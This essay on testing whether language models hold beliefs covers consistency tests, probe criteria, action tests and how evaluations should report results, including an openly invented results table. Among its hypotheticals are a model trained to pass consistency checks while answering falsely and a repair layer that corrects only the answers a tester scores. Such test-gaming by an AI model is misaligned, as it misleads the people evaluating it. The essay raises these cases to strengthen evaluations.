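A tester can check whether a model contradicts itself only because it was asked about each statement separately. The tester asks, "Can it be true that all mammals have hair, that whales are mammals, and that whales have no hair?" If the model says no but still asserts all three when asked again in the same conversation, separate questioning can't explain the contradiction, because the model has considered the statements together and recognised the conflict. Anyone who attributes all three beliefs to the model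 would then have to stop attributing one of them or say that the model isn't expressing what it believes.

The tester should specify in advance which answers would count against the account. If the model repairs the contradiction, its answers to closely related questions in the same conversation, such as whether a newborn whale might have hair, should also reflect the new answer. If none of them do, the model has probably changed one answer without combining any beliefs.

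### From consistency to belief

Some researchers reason in the opposite direction, arguing that if a model's answers agree across thousands of linked questions, the best explanation is that one set of beliefs produces them all. This is a reasonable argument against chance agreement, but agreement can have other causes. Here are three imaginary models that would do well on some consistency tests.

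One model answers the first question about whales at random, then chooses each later answer to agree with its earlier ones. It never contradicts itself within a conversation, but it says that whales are mammals in only half of its conversations. Asking each question in a fresh context would reveal the inconsistency, because the model would have no earlier answers to match.

The next model has learned to pass the test because it was rewarded during training whenever its answers obeyed the rules. It now says in every fresh context that whales are fish, that no fish have hair and that whales have no hair. These answers are consistent, but the first and third are false. Asking the questions in fresh contexts wouldn't reveal the errors, but checking the answers for accuracy would.

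A model trained to be consistent may still have beliefs, since people also learn to be consistent at school. The test is whether its consistency extends beyond the kinds of question it was trained on. Sokol and colleagues similarly suggest testing whether models trained to resist pressure also resist new kinds of pressure and pressure on new propositions.

The last model has a repair layer, a separate program like those Kassner and colleagues built, which changes its answers before the user sees them. The underlying model still answers that whales have no hair, so the corrected answers are poor evidence of what it believes. One could instead attribute the belief to the whole system. That would be more convincing if the corrected answer also guided what the system did next, such as how it sorted a list of animals. If the program corrected only the answers a tester scored, the system would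 still act as if whales had no hair.

A defender can fairly object that few real models were built like these, and that consistency would be more impressive in a model that nobody had trained to be consistent. But a model could also be consistent because it tracked something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many properties obey the same logical rules as truth. For example, a model that answered according to what is true in one fictional world would be as consistent as that world, even if the model didn't believe that world was real.

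### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model. They propose that a researcher who finds a representation of truth there should check it against four criteria. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about matters the model should know | It marks "Paris is in France" as true |
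| Coherence | It obeys logic and probability, and survives rewording | It marks "Paris is not in France" as false |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | A probe trained on cities also works on animals |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it changes what the model says |

High accuracy does not show that a probe detects truth, because many other properties can coincide with truth in a set of simple factual statements. Earlier researchers had trained probes that classified statements correctly over 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements about common facts, such as that Paris is not the capital of France, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

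Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, because a researcher can't read a model's beliefs about new subjects if each subject needs its own probe. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence that models don't fully meet this requirement. In one study, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negated.

These criteria apply to a representation at one time. If a probe reads "whales have hair" as false in one prompt and both premises as true in others, the representation fails the coherence test, because every fresh context starts from the same trained model. The result is less clear if the reading changes from false to true after the model is asked about the premises. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must stay stable during a conversation, since new information can be a good reason to change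 them.

Goldstein and Levinstein put more weight on action. On one influential theory, someone who believes a statement tends to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were true. They find the best evidence of such behaviour in coding agents, which break a task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But they note that users set an agent's goals, that agents often start each session without memory, and that conflicting parts of their training may make their behaviour inconsistent. They conclude that the question remains open.

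An action test could help with the whale case. A tester might ask a coding agent to write a program that picks out the animals from which a laboratory could collect hair, and include whales in the data. If the agent's programs regularly selected whales while the agent denied in conversation that whales have hair, that would be a reason to doubt that the denial reflects what it believes. But the task makes the agent consider whether each animal on the list has hair, so it isn't a neutral measure.

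Earlier context can also influence actions. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. The GPT-3 version of ChatGPT tended to offer more after playing the recipient, but the GPT-4 version's offers didn't change. Playing the recipient may have led the older model to take into account how an offer looks from that side, much as a premise question can lead a model to take a fact into account.

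### What an evaluation should report

A violation rate alone can't support a claim about belief, so the researcher should also report how the target answers change when the related questions are present. This table shows invented results for 200 triplets. The correct target answer is yes for half of them and no for the rest, so a model can't do well by always answering yes.

| What comes before the target question | Correct target answers |
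|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| Two other questions on the same subject, unanswered | 65% |
| The two premise questions, unanswered | 76% |
| The two premise questions and the model's own answers | 81% |
| The two premise questions, with a wrong answer inserted for one | 48% |

The other questions on the subject raised accuracy by 3 points, possibly because of the topic or the longer prompt. The premise questions raised it by another 11 points. This suggests that the model had stored relevant facts but didn't use them at first, unless the questions changed how it read the target question. The model's own answers added 5 points, while a wrong answer lowered accuracy below its starting level.

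If the researcher reported only the first and fourth rows, a reader would see a 19-point improvement but couldn't tell how much came from raising the questions and how much from answering them.

The researcher also has to estimate the uncertainty in each difference. Suppose the 11-point gain varies between triplets with a standard deviation of 35 points. With 200 triplets, the standard error is 35 ÷ √200, or about 2.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 16 points. Asking the same triplet more often makes its result more precise, but the researcher needs more triplets to show whether the effect is general. The report should give the rate at which answers changed, because the chance that a model changes its answer at least once depends heavily on how many times the researcher asks.

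Consistency can rise while accuracy falls, so the report should give both for each condition, along with the number of cases where the rule applied.

How the researcher interprets an answer can also affect the result. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring a model's degree of belief as the probability of agreement divided by the combined probability of agreement and disagreement. If a model agrees with probability 0.3, disagrees with probability 0.1 and otherwise declines to answer, its degree of belief is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. This is a sensible way to handle refusals, but it leaves out that the model declined 60% of the time, so researchers should report that figure too.

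Finally, the researcher should state whose belief the evaluation is about. To make a claim about the model, the researcher has to compare answers across fresh contexts. If the claim is about one conversation, all the answers have to come from that conversation. For a claim about a persona, the researcher has to use the same persona in every prompt and check that the model hasn't adopted a different one partway through. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's reasoning in a single run can change its stated probabilities considerably, so a claim about the model should average over many runs.
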